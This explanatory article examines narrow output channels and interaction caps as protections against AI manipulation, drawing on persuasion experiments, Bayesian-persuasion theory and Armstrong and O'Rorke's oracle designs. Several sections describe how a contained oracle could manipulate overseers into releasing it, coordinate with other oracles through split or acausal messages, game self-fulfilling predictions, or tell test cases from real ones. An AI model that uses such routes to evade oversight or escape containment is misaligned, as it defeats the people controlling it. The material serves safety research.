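# Low-bandwidth channels and interaction limits as protection for human judgment

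## What are narrow channels and interaction limits, and what should they prevent?

Low-bandwidth channels and interaction limits are meant to protect people from an AI system by restricting how much of its output reaches them. A channel is the route that output takes, such as a chat window or a display that can show only "yes" or "no". Designers can make the channel narrow, so that it carries only a few different messages, or leave it wide and cap the number of exchanges or the time a person spends with the AI. Nearly all such proposals are motivated by the worry that a very capable AI might manipulate people, changing what they believe or value in ways they would object to if they understood what was happening.

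Suppose a man asks a very capable AI whether he should move his mother, who has dementia, into a care home against her wishes. They talk for an hour. The AI raises considerations he hadn't thought of and answers his objections, and by the end he is sure what to do. He may have heard good reasons, or the AI may have picked whichever truths and half-truths would lead a man like him to a conclusion fixed in advance. He can't easily tell which happened, and later events may not settle it, since they don't prove a moral judgment right or wrong the way they do a weather forecast.

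Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale (for instance, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance). The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to move their ratings. The bot argued for leniency on acts a person had first rated above five and for strictness on those rated below five. On average, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and both shifts were still there two weeks later. Participants found this bot about as convincing as a control bot that discussed non-moral matters, which the researchers take as a sign that nobody noticed the attempt to sway them.

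That last inference is weak, since a person can find a bot unconvincing without suspecting it, or suspect it and still be convinced. The sample was also small and young, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate twice, though the researchers report checks against this. Still, participants changed their ratings even though the bot chose its side based on their starting scores, not the merits of the case.

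People can also feel convinced by an adviser without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants judged the AI more trustworthy and more convincing than the human, yet donations did not differ between the groups. If people's impression of an adviser is such a poor guide to how much it has influenced them, there is some reason to look for a protection that doesn't depend on their noticing the influence.

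### Manipulation and honest persuasion

Manipulation influences people by bypassing their reasoning instead of giving them good reasons. In the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which has open goals, supplies facts and evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up to the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator exploits biases or misrepresents information so that the listener never properly scrutinizes the case. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Threats are a form of coercion because they work by restricting a person's options, but a narrow channel would make them harder to deliver too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation is often covert, and most dangerous when the target does not fully realize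 how or why their judgment is shifting.

Real conversations mix good and bad influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for the health benefits of exercise while shaming the client about his body. The ideal filter would let the evidence through and stop the shaming, but it may be hard to build. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that the frequency of manipulative cues in the model's messages did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A monitor that counted such cues could therefore miss the conversations that influenced people most. Limits on quantity are attractive because nobody has to sort good influence from bad.

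Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, where someone subverts a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, where the person ends up worse off. A narrow channel mostly addresses process harm. A one-word answer leaves little room to subvert someone's reasoning, but it can still be false, and the person who acts on it can still get hurt.

### Where people have proposed limits

Much of the early thinking concerned the oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Its designers isolate it from machinery and networks and let it communicate through text. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* explains that isolation is not enough, because the AI can manipulate the people who read its answers into releasing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tested this by playing the confined AI against gatekeepers who would earn $10 if they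 refused to release him. Three out of five let him out. Five informal games are weak evidence about machines, though Yudkowsky had only human powers of argument. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) concludes from such results that once an untrusted AI passes some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with it. Its recommendations also cover narrower channels, because an AI restricted to outputting images could hide messages in them.

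Limits also appear in plans for training AI. An overseer is a person, possibly helped by AI systems, whose judgments train or check an AI. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano considers a large group of copies of one overseer who divide a hard question among themselves. This set-up is meant for iterated amplification, a training scheme in which a new AI learns from what such a group produces. Christiano defines an attack as an input that makes a member of the group stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Adding members doesn't protect the group, because an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt the others. Christiano proposes breaking each question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, so no single overseer sees much.

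In ordinary chatbot use, people worry about how much users talk to the AI, even though it may have no hidden goal and users are free to leave. These users aren't guarding a contained AI or supervising a training run. The usual remedy is to cap conversations, which some companies have tried.

### Four kinds of limit

Information theory supplies a unit for the width of a channel. A bit is the amount of information in one yes/no answer, and *k* bits can distinguish 2^*k* different messages. Five bits distinguish 32 messages and ten bits 1,024. Four kinds of limit restrict what gets through:

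- A limit on the size of a message caps its length, in bits or in words.
- A limit on the set of permitted messages gives the AI a list and lets it choose one entry. The entries can be long. If doctors have approved sixteen leaflets of ten pages each, an AI that picks one for a patient sends only four bits, although the patient reads ten pages.
- A limit on the number of exchanges caps how many times question and answer can go back and forth.
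- A limit on time caps the minutes or days of contact, however much passes in them.

The leaflets show why the size of a message and how much of it the AI chooses need separate names. A person can read a great deal while the AI contributes almost nothing, because other people wrote and checked the text beforehand. If the AI writes ten pages freely, the result may look the same on the screen, but the AI has chosen every word.

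Limiting the size of each message also achieves little without a limit on the number of messages. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagine that people trust any message of up to five bits, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each half would be safe alone, but the two oracles could coordinate on a ten-bit message that nobody had approved. The same risk arises with a single oracle that tries to maximize its reward over a series of questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke want its reward to depend only on its next answer.

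All four limits cap what reaches the person but not what the AI learns about the person. If someone types pages of private history to an AI that can answer only "yes" or "no", the AI can use that history to choose each answer. The input can be restricted too, but *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates this as less useful than restricting the output. A highly intelligent system could deduce a great deal from any question, and the people asking would have no way to know how much they had revealed.

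### The counting argument and the exposure argument

One argument for these limits is that a channel that can carry fewer different messages can carry fewer harmful ones, and people can more easily check each one that remains.

Checking the permitted messages matters because an AI chooses which one to send. Cutting the number of harmful messages from a million to ten is little help if the AI can find one of the ten. Armstrong and O'Rourke's model pessimistically assumes that an unrestricted oracle always has at least one output available that leads to its release. A small set of permitted messages offers a realistic chance of excluding every harmful one. Designers can inspect every message on a list, or they can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones, which depends on the estimate being correct.

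Christiano has tried to estimate how many queries people could check for attacks. One person who writes a test query every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. With tools that generate many candidates and a search that favours suspicious ones, he thinks people could find out whether 100 million random queries contain an attack. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on 10^8 queries and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10^30, and does not know where between them attacks would begin. Sets of 10^8 and 10^30 possible messages correspond to about 27 and 100 bits per message, or very roughly a short phrase and a long sentence. Both thresholds are one researcher's intuitions and have not been tested by experiment.

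The exposure argument is instead that influence grows with the amount of contact. El-Sayed and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. An AI can adjust its approach to each reply, which the author of a pamphlet cannot do, and over a long conversation it can move a person in steps too small to notice. On this view, a message that would be harmless on its own can do harm as the fiftieth in a series, and inspecting messages one by one would not reveal the harm.

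Some evidence supports this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people who discussed a political issue with GPT-4o shifted their opinion 41% more than people who read a single AI-written message, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Those conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so they provide little evidence about weeks of use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real chatbot use, describes a group of conversations of roughly ten to more than 200 exchanges in which people asked the AI for permission and approval in matters such as dating, spending and careers, and often adopted its verdicts as their own standards. It is unclear whether the long conversations caused this, since people who want to be told what to do may also keep talking for longer.

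Influence may also grow unevenly. In the five-turn dialogues of *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), acceptance of the persuader's message generally rose over the first turns and then levelled off. If that pattern is common, most of the influence would occur long before a conversation reached a cap of thirty exchanges.

The two arguments can give opposite advice about the same design. Consider an AI that sends one message of five thousand words and then falls silent. By the exposure argument this is fairly mild, with one contact and no chance to adapt. By the counting argument it is about as bad as a design can be, because the number of possible messages is astronomical and nobody could check them. Now consider a companion app that chooses among twenty approved phrases, all day, for a year. Any single phrase would pass inspection, and the contact is enormous. (The counting argument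 does object to the app once someone adds up the bits over the whole year, but a person who checks only the list of phrases would miss that.)

How exposure is measured also matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters in text conversations about British policy. The AI wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54 and shifted opinions further, even after the debaters had been coached. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words per reply and a human writing pace, its lead over the coached debaters, 4.1 points on a 100-point scale, disappeared, although its conversations had as many turns as before. A cap on turns would therefore have missed what made the difference, which was the length of the replies, their speed, or both. We can't tell which mattered more, because the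 researchers limited them together. Even the restricted AI moved people about as far as the coached debaters did, nearly ten points more than a neutral chat.

The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, and they attribute its lead to the greater amount of information it could supply. A limit that blocks bad arguments also blocks good explanations. Under a cap tight enough to stop a skilled manipulator, the man with the difficult question about his mother would also miss considerations that had not occurred to him.

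## How much influence fits into a very short message?

Every bit that designers take away from a channel halves the number of messages they have to worry about. Suppose that a share *p* of all possible messages is harmful, and that designers permit *m* messages which they draw at random. Each draw has a chance of 1−*p* of turning up a harmless message, so the whole list is clean with probability (1−*p*)^*m*. As an illustration, let *p* be one in a billion. A list of 10^8 messages is then clean about 90% of the time. A list of 10^30 is practically never clean, and would contain about 10^21 harmful messages on average. (These are the two sizes that Christiano finds fairly safe and fairly unsafe. The one in a billion is made up.)

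Each extra bit doubles the list of messages and squares the probability that it contains no harmful ones. If designers start from 10^8 messages and add six bits one at a time, that probability falls from 90% to 82%, 67%, 45%, 20%, 4% and finally 0.2%. Six bits encode one character from a set of 64, so a designer who misjudged the safe length by a single character could lose nearly all the protection. The safe length also depends on *p*, which nobody has measured. If one message in a million is harmful, the list of 10^8 already holds about a hundred harmful ones.

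The calculation simplifies a lot. It assumes that short and long messages are equally likely to do harm, which probably makes short messages look worse than they are, because a single word has no room for a misleading argument. It assumes that designers pick messages blindly, though they could read them and reject some. It also assumes that the AI is searching for a harmful message. An AI that picked at random would do harm one time in a billion, however long the list was.

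A more serious problem is that the calculation treats harm as a property of the message. If the list contains only "guilty" and "innocent", both words would pass any inspection, but whether they do harm depends on when the sender uses them. If the sender might face ten different situations, there are 2^10 = 1,024 fixed rules for which word to send in each, and an inspector who approves the two words has not checked any of those rules.

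### A prosecutor with one bit

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a sender can gain by choosing such a rule. The receiver updates her beliefs correctly and knows that the sender wants to steer her. In the main example, the receiver is a judge and the sender is a prosecutor, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time.

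Without any report, the judge acquits everyone because each defendant is probably innocent, and she is right 70% of the time. If the prosecutor's investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants and is always right.

The prosecutor can do better for himself by choosing an investigation that always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, and does the same for three in seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" report. When the judge hears "guilty", she knows that the chance of guilt is exactly one half. She is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. So she convicts 60 people, half of them innocent. She is right about 70 of the 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits,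 which is the same number as if she had received no report.

The tie makes little difference. If the prosecutor reported "guilty" for 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, the judge would strictly prefer to convict, and the prosecutor would get 59 convictions.

He can't get more than 60, because a rational judge's beliefs have to average out to what she believed at the start. If some reports raise her estimate of guilt above 30%, others have to lower it. She convicts only if her estimate reaches 50%, so the prosecutor does best with reports that leave it at either 50% or zero. Her average estimate is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. In general, if the starting probability is *q* and the receiver acts at a threshold of *T*, the sender can get the action he wants at most a fraction *q*/*T* of the time (or always, if *q* is already above *T*).

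The formula suggests that the judge could also protect herself, whatever the width of the channel, by demanding more certainty before she convicts. If she required 90% certainty and the prosecutor adjusted to it, he would get 0.3/0.9, or about 33 convictions per 100, and only about three of those people would be innocent. She would be right nearly 97% of the time. But she would have to stick to that standard even when she thought guilt was more likely than not.

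The prosecutor needs only one bit to do all this. If he could send a file of five hundred pages instead, the judge would still either convict or acquit. He could replace every file that leads to a conviction with the word "convict", and she would still convict, because an average of beliefs that each justify conviction also justifies it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, for decisions in general, a sender who only recommends an action can achieve anything he could with a richer set of messages. A strategic sender therefore loses nothing from a one-bit cap when the decision has two options. An honest sender could use the same bit to make the judge right every time.

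The prosecutor's "innocent" reports are always true, because he gains nothing by reporting a guilty defendant as innocent. Only his "guilty" reports, which push the judge towards the verdict he wants, are sometimes false. His rule helps him only because the judge would otherwise acquit. If she started out more than 50% sure of guilt, his best investigation would find out nothing. Similarly, an adviser who likes what a person already intends to do can keep quiet, and a cap on messages doesn't prevent that.

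### Does the judge know the rule?

The example depends on the prosecutor committing to a reporting rule. He chooses the investigation before he knows the result, the judge sees which investigation he chose, and he has to report the outcome truthfully. Without that commitment he would say "guilty" every time. The judge would expect this and ignore him.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where they think it is reasonable to assume that the sender can commit. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Schools fix a grading policy before they grade anyone, and medical researchers register the design of a trial before they enrol patients. Where a sender can't commit, the model still gives an upper bound on his gain, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would gain him more.

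A trained AI model partly fits the assumption, because its rule for turning facts into answers stays fixed unless someone retrains it, and people could study that rule over thousands of answers. But the upper bound also requires the receiver to know the rule, and most users of an AI don't. Someone who wrongly takes a one-word answer to be honest can end up far worse off than the judge. The table compares the possibilities for 100 defendants, and every report in it uses one bit or less.

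| How the prosecutor reports | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 70 |
| "Guilty" for the guilty only | 30 | 100 |
| "Guilty" for the guilty and for 30 of the innocent | 60 | 70 |
| Always "guilty", and the judge knows it | 0 | 70 |
| Always "guilty", and the judge believes it | 100 | 30 |

In the last case, the judge would have done better with no report. A one-bit message limits the damage because it can't lead to an outcome other than the two the judge was already considering. The choice between them depends on how the prosecutor uses the bit and how much the judge trusts it.

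### Few messages, many options

People often choose among more than two actions, and then a tight cap does restrain a strategic sender. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2019) limit the sender to *k* messages in the same kind of model. The cap makes no difference once *k* reaches the number of actions or the number of possible situations, whichever is smaller. Below that point, it can greatly reduce what the sender gains. In one example, the sender gets everything she wants with eight messages and an eighth of that with two.

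They also prove that a sender with *k* messages to choose from gains at most 2/(*k*−1) of her current payoff from an extra one, if payoffs are counted from the worst outcome she could face. Going from two messages to three could at most triple her payoff, while going from 101 to 102 could add at most 2%. So trimming a few entries from a long list of messages is unlikely to restrain a strategic sender much, and most of the effect comes from cutting the list to a handful.

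The receiver does not always gain what the sender loses, as another of Aybas and Turkel's examples shows, retold here with patients and treatments. Of 120 patients, treatment A suits 60, B suits 30 and C suits 30. Each patient buys a treatment if at least 80% sure it is the right one, and otherwise buys nothing. The seller earns the same from any sale.

With three messages, the seller loses nothing by being honest. She tells each patient which treatment suits them, and all 120 buy the right one. With two messages, her best plan is to say "A" to the 60 patients whom it suits and to 15 of the others, which makes "A" correct exactly 80% of the time. The remaining 45 hear the other message, can't tell whether they need B or C, and buy nothing. Her sales fall from 120 to 75. The patients also do worse, since 15 buy the wrong treatment and 45 go without one that would have helped. In the model's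 payoffs, the harm to those 15 exactly cancels the benefit to the 60 who bought correctly, so the patients as a group do no better than if they had never asked.

Now suppose patients buy at 70% certainty. Two messages let the seller sell to everyone. She says "A" to the patients who need A and to 20 of those who need C, and "B" to the patients who need B and to the other 10 who need C. Each message is right 75% of the time, and every patient who needs C buys the wrong treatment. Aybas and Turkel describe this as a general pattern in such games, where senders with few messages target common cases and say too little about unlikely ones. That is worrying for a safety measure, because a warning about a rare danger is often the message people most need.

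They see something similar in credit ratings, where a few letters stand for a complicated judgment about risk. They cite work by Griffin and Tang on 916 collateralized debt obligations (bundles of loans that banks sliced up and sold), which one major agency rated between 1997 and 2007. On average, the agency gave its top grade, AAA, to 75.5% of each deal, while its own model supported only 63.4%. Among deals issued before April 2007, 1.3% of the AAA slices met the agency's published standard for AAA, and 92.5% met only the standard for the grade below. These figures fit a sender who stretches a favourable label as far as investors will accept. They would also fit an agency that sincerely thought its model was too pessimistic, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

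A receiver can lose from a narrow channel even when the sender is on her side. In *Persuasion with Limited Communication*, Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2016) study a seller who sets a price for one buyer. A mediator who wants to maximize the seller's revenue knows what the item is worth to the buyer and sends her a signal. If the buyer's value can take *n* levels and the mediator has only *M* signals, then in some markets even the best use of those signals brings the seller only on the order of *M*/*n* of the revenue she would get with full information. With two signals and a thousand levels, that is a fraction of one percent.

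If the mediator instead wants to maximize the total benefit to the buyer and seller together, the number of signals he needs to get close to the best outcome grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so squaring the number of levels only doubles it. A channel wide enough for one goal can therefore be much too narrow for another. Both are worst-case results, though, and in an ordinary market the seller might lose much less.

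### Less than one bit per decision

If one bit per decision is too much, designers could make many decisions share one short report. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) analyses this case. A firm presents many projects to investors, and each project is equally likely to be good or bad. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With one yes/no message per project, the firm can get 4/7 of its projects approved, or about 57%.

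Then the investors halve the number of messages. If the firm sends messages about only half of its projects, 2/7 of the total, about 29%, win approval. It does better by sending one message for each pair of projects, saying "good" whenever both are good and one time in six when only one is. Investors who hear "good" believe each project has a 7/8 probability of being good and approve both, which raises the approval rate to a third. With a very large number of projects and a more complicated rule covering all of them jointly, the firm can get close to 51.9%, about a tenth fewer approvals than before the cut.

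The cut has so little effect because a slanted report contains less information than an honest one. Information theory measures how much a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty, which can be less than one bit even when the message is a yes or a no. The firm's best report with no limit carries about 0.69 bits per project. The same calculation gives 0.28 bits per defendant for the prosecutor's slanted report and 0.88 for a fully honest one.

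Tightening a cap limits honest reports before it limits slanted ones. Suppose a court allows half a bit per defendant, and each report covers a very large number of defendants. Le Treust and Tomala's theorem implies that the prosecutor could still get close to 60% of defendants convicted. An honest reporter with the same allowance could no longer identify every guilty person, and a standard formula puts the judge's best possible accuracy at about 93%. That is still far better than the 70% the judge gets with the prosecutor. The prosecutor would lose convictions only if the cap fell below 0.28 bits. By then the honest reporter would be down to about 85% correct verdicts, halfway between the 70% the judge would get with no report and the 100% possible with an uncapped honest report.

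A sender can tie decisions together like this only if it can plan over the whole batch and the receiver accepts reports about the batch. An AI that answers several short questions in a row might combine its answers in a similar way, which is why oracle designers try to isolate each answer from the next.

### Leaving things out with good intentions

An adviser may leave things out without trying to steer anyone. In *Attention Management* (2020), Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei consider a principal who wants only what is best for the agent's decision, and an agent for whom processing information takes effort. The agent takes that effort into account and may ignore part of what she receives. The principal doesn't, so he would like her to be more attentive than she chooses to be. They prove that giving her all the information is always best only if the decision involves a single issue. With several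 issues, the principal sometimes does better by holding back information about one so that she attends to another.

A doctor might leave out a drug's minor side effects when talking to a patient who has just heard a frightening diagnosis. If the doctor explains them all, the patient may never take in the warning about mixing the drug with alcohol. Leaving them out could lead to a better decision even though the patient knows less.

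A well-meaning adviser may even slant the information he does give. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), a follow-up by the same economists, works through an example with three possible states of the world. The adviser's best policy distorts the truth when attention takes moderate effort, and as the effort rises further, the policy switches from understating the state to exaggerating it.

Liu (2022) reaches a related conclusion in a doctoral dissertation on financial intermediaries, who present evidence selectively when their reports have a space limit. Under a tight limit, helpful and manipulative AIs both have to leave out nearly everything they know, so a person who notices that something is missing learns very little about which kind of AI they are dealing with.

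### Picking the right facts

Selective reporting still takes some effort, because the sender has to work out which facts to report. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, Wojtowicz (2024) considers a sender who has a collection of true facts and must find a subset that will make the receiver believe some claim with at least a given probability. Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means that anyone can quickly check a proposed subset, but computer scientists believe that no method can find one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because each new fact can change what the others imply. In the worst case, the effort grows exponentially with the number of facts.

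Wojtowicz uses this to help explain why people can be persuaded even when all the information is public. They could in principle look for the best selection of facts themselves, but accepting someone else's selection is much easier. Unlike the judge in the prosecutor example, his receiver updates on the facts without considering why the sender chose them.

This difficulty does little to protect people from selective reporting when messages are short. With 100 facts and no limit on length, the sender has 2^100 possible selections, or about 10^30. If a message can hold at most three facts, there are only 166,750 selections, and a computer can try them all. The cap may rule out every convincing selection, but if one remains, the sender will find it.

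The theorem also concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. A sender who has a hundred noisy measurements and wants people to believe that the true value is high only needs to report the highest ones. Dughmi and colleagues prove a similar hardness result for a sender who designs a reporting rule with a limited number of signals. In general, even getting within a fixed factor of the best rule is NP-hard. But a sender can do harm without the best rule, and the prosecutor's rule can be calculated in one line of arithmetic.

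### What a size cap stops

Some attacks need long messages. An argument that leads someone to a bad conclusion through a dozen plausible steps won't fit into ten words, and neither will the large amount of information that gave Hackenburg and colleagues' AI its lead over the debaters. Other attacks might depend on very unusual messages, such as a strange string of words that sets off a bad reaction in a reader or in an AI that helps the overseer. Designers can exclude nearly all of these by permitting only a short list of ordinary messages. The counting argument works for these attacks because the harm is in the message, where people can look for it.

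Short threats and short lies are harder to exclude with a length limit alone. Restricting the AI to a list of messages that people have read can keep out threats but not lies, because "the defendant is guilty" can be true in one case and a lie in another. Such a list also can't keep out reports that are true but selective. The designer would have to check the AI's answers against the facts.

Detecting a dishonest investigation can be easy when the facts are known. For example, a judge could secretly include ten defendants whom she knows to be innocent. An honest investigation will clear all ten. The prosecutor's investigation clears each of them with probability 4/7, so the chance that it clears all ten is about 0.4%. One bit per answer is enough for this test. The test assumes that whoever writes the reports can't tell the test cases from the real ones, but a very capable AI might be able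 to. It also needs cases with known answers, and there may not be any for someone deciding whether to move his mother into a care home.

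## Is an AI safe to consult if it can only choose from a short list of answers?

Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers, and its answer is checked against what later happens. It is one of two designs in their 2017 paper, and the one that relies on a narrow channel. In *Three Oracle designs* (2016), Armstrong had already drafted three ways to get useful information safely from an oracle.

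Their model treats the oracle as an AI that only maximizes its reward, which is the score people give its answer. It also assumes that some message would persuade people to release the AI, which could then give itself the highest score. If the top score is 1 and an honest answer to a hard question would earn 0.9 on average, the oracle would instead send a message with a 95% chance of getting it released, because that message is worth at least 0.95.

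The low-bandwidth design doesn't change what the oracle wants. It takes the dangerous message away, in four steps:

1. People write a list, *L*, of the answers the oracle may give, including a blank one for silence. The list has to be so short that picking an entry takes fewer bits than the smallest message they think could get the oracle released.
2. They ask a question that one of the entries answers, and decide how they will score the result.
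3. The oracle picks an entry and sends nothing else.
4. People read it, wait until they can tell how good it was, and award the score. Only then may they ask anything else.

If no entry leads to release, the oracle does best by picking the one that will earn the highest score.

### Why the score covers a single answer

Armstrong and O'Rorke consider two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. The danger depends on whether people can check the first half on its own.

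Engineers looking for a leak at one of 1,024 valves, divided into 32 sectors with one pressure gauge each, can split the question between two oracles. The first oracle names a sector. The engineers read the gauge there, score the oracle and shut it down before asking the second which valve in that sector is leaking, so neither oracle gains by helping the other. But if the engineers want the combination of a lock with 1,024 settings, they can't test half a combination, so they can't score either oracle until someone has read both halves. If some pair of answers would get the oracles released, each can supply its half of that pair, and both will receive more reward than they would for opening the lock.

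A single oracle that maximized its total score could do the same over a series of answers, so Armstrong and O'Rorke want it to maximize its score for only one episode. An episode is one question, one answer and one score.

In a comment on *Oracle paper*, the forum post in which Armstrong announced the work, a reader asked why anyone should assume this, since it seemed like assuming that the AI will "play nice". Someone replied that people give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can define a goal that stops at the end of the episode and train the oracle to pursue it.

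In practice, people train a model on scores and get whatever goals the training produces. Commenters on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* argued about what those goals would be. One imagined a training method that scrambles the model whenever it fails an episode and leaves it alone when it succeeds. After long enough, this should leave a model that succeeds in every future episode, and it might well do so by arranging easy questions for itself. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts the model after each episode in the direction that would have improved that episode's score, so it should work against a model that gives up points now for points later. Another commenter thought that training might still produce models with long-term goals, if those are simpler or easier to find. Nobody settled this by experiment.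 The post calls Armstrong and O'Rorke's claim that their designs are "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading, partly because training may not produce an oracle with the intended goal.

### Answers that make themselves true

People act on a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can change the thing it predicts. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's example, an oracle predicts that a share will rise, and investors who hear this buy the share and push up its price.

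Suppose an oracle must name one of three shares and earns a point for each percent that share rises. Without its prediction, share A would rise 5%, B 4% and C 1%. If investors' buying adds three percentage points to the rise of whichever share it names, naming A earns 8 points, B 7 and C 4. The oracle names A, which would have risen most anyway. But if C is a small company, buying might add ten percentage points to its rise instead of three. Naming C would then earn 11 points, so the oracle would name C, which would rise most only because the oracle named it.

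Armstrong and O'Rorke call the scoring *top answer preserving* when the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks:

argmax over *o*′ in *L* of E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax over *o*′ in *L* of E(*R*(*o*′))

Here *o* is what the oracle sends, ∅ is the blank answer, and *R*(*o*′) is the score of entry *o*′. The left side picks the entry that would score best if the oracle sent the blank answer, and the right side picks the entry that scores best when people see it. The share question passes this test with the three-point rise and fails it with the ten-point jump. Only the top entry has to stay the same, so it doesn't matter that A rises 8% instead of 5%. But people can't apply the test without some idea of how everyone would react to each answer, including answers the oracle never sends.

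Choosing which research project to fund raises a similar difficulty, because funding helps any project that gets it. If people fund only the oracle's choice, they also have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest funding a second project too, drawn at random from the list, and scoring the oracle by how much better its choice turns out than the random one. People may judge "better" however they like, and the oracle has to predict their judgment.

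In *Contest*, a forum post offering $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong (2019) applies this to choosing among a million AI safety projects, with a year's wait before the comparison. Picking one project in a million takes about 20 bits. If people trusted only five bits at a time, they would need at least four rounds, which would take four years at one year per score.

The judges also know which project the oracle chose, and may favour it for that reason. One entry in *Contest* has the oracle rank a million experiments while a program keeps the ranking secret. The program picks three experiments at random, people run them, and experts rank the results. The oracle earns its score only if its ranking of the three agrees with the experts'. Afterwards the program reveals the oracle's ten favourites. This deals with the bias, but a choice of ten experiments from a million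 can carry about 178 bits, far more than the 100 or so that worry Christiano.

Self-fulfilling answers are also a problem for later designs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI trained to explain and predict without goals of its own, notes that several forecasts may each be correct if published, so the AI effectively chooses between them. For instance, a forecast that a bank has a 2% chance of failing may be accurate because it keeps savers calm, while a forecast of 95% may be accurate because it makes them panic. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) states that a probability *p* is consistent if the event really has probability *p* once people have read the forecast. Several values can often satisfy this condition, and "choosing among them is an act".

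An oracle may also prefer some self-confirming forecasts to others. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle that takes its own influence into account has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and a world without free people might be very predictable. An oracle that can only choose from a few harmless answers has much less ability to bring about such a world. Armstrong accepts that its answers are self-confirming and claims only that the short list limits the damage.

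### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the motive to manipulate. After the oracle writes its answer, a random event decides whether anyone reads it. Usually people read it, and the oracle gets no score. Occasionally, say one time in a hundred, a machine hides the answer and scores it against what people later observe. Since only unread answers are scored, the oracle gains nothing by influencing a reader, and it can write at any length. The drawback is that it predicts what happens if nobody reads its answer. This makes no difference for an earthquake, but reading a prediction about a bank failure can affect whether the bank fails. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that in such cases the prediction describes the wrong world, because somebody has read it.

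The design also depends on people not asking again when the machine hides an answer, which is when they will want to. A commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message. The machine might hide the message many times, but someone would eventually read it and let the oracle out. The reply was again that the oracle optimizes only for the current episode. But an episode with a hidden answer stays open until people learn the truth, so if they ask again and read the second answer before then, it could affect the first answer's score.

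Another commenter suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will stay hidden too, so people could ask as often as they liked. The objection was that the oracle would then be predicting a strange world. If the machine hides one answer in a hundred, it hides three in a row one time in a million, and by then the person asking would probably be frustrated and behaving oddly. The reply recommended hiding answers less often and not allowing repeat questions.

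The random event must also be trustworthy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a true random number generator for a closely related scheme, because a deceptive AI could not manipulate it. But the AI would also have to believe that the number was random, and people can't guarantee that.

### Cooperation between oracles

The forum post *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes how low-bandwidth oracles might cooperate even if people kept them apart. Each oracle would reason that others like it face the same choice, and would send a fragment that fits with what the others are likely to send. Together the fragments would bring about a hostile AI, which would reward every oracle that took part. Writers on these forums call this acausal trade because the parties never communicate and rely only on predicting each other.

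The post adds that this depends on how the oracles reason, what they are rewarded for and what precautions people take. A commenter points out that building only one oracle wouldn't rule it out, since the oracle might not be sure it was the only one. Someone replied that the plan works only if the hostile AI arrives before the scores are due.

Oracles that cannot communicate seem unlikely to combine their answers into a longer message. They would have to settle independently on the same message, code and division of work, and each controls only a few bits. The task is much easier for oracles that answer in turn and can see the earlier answers, because each can continue the message. People who want to use several oracles should therefore either score each one before starting the next, or run them all at once in isolation.

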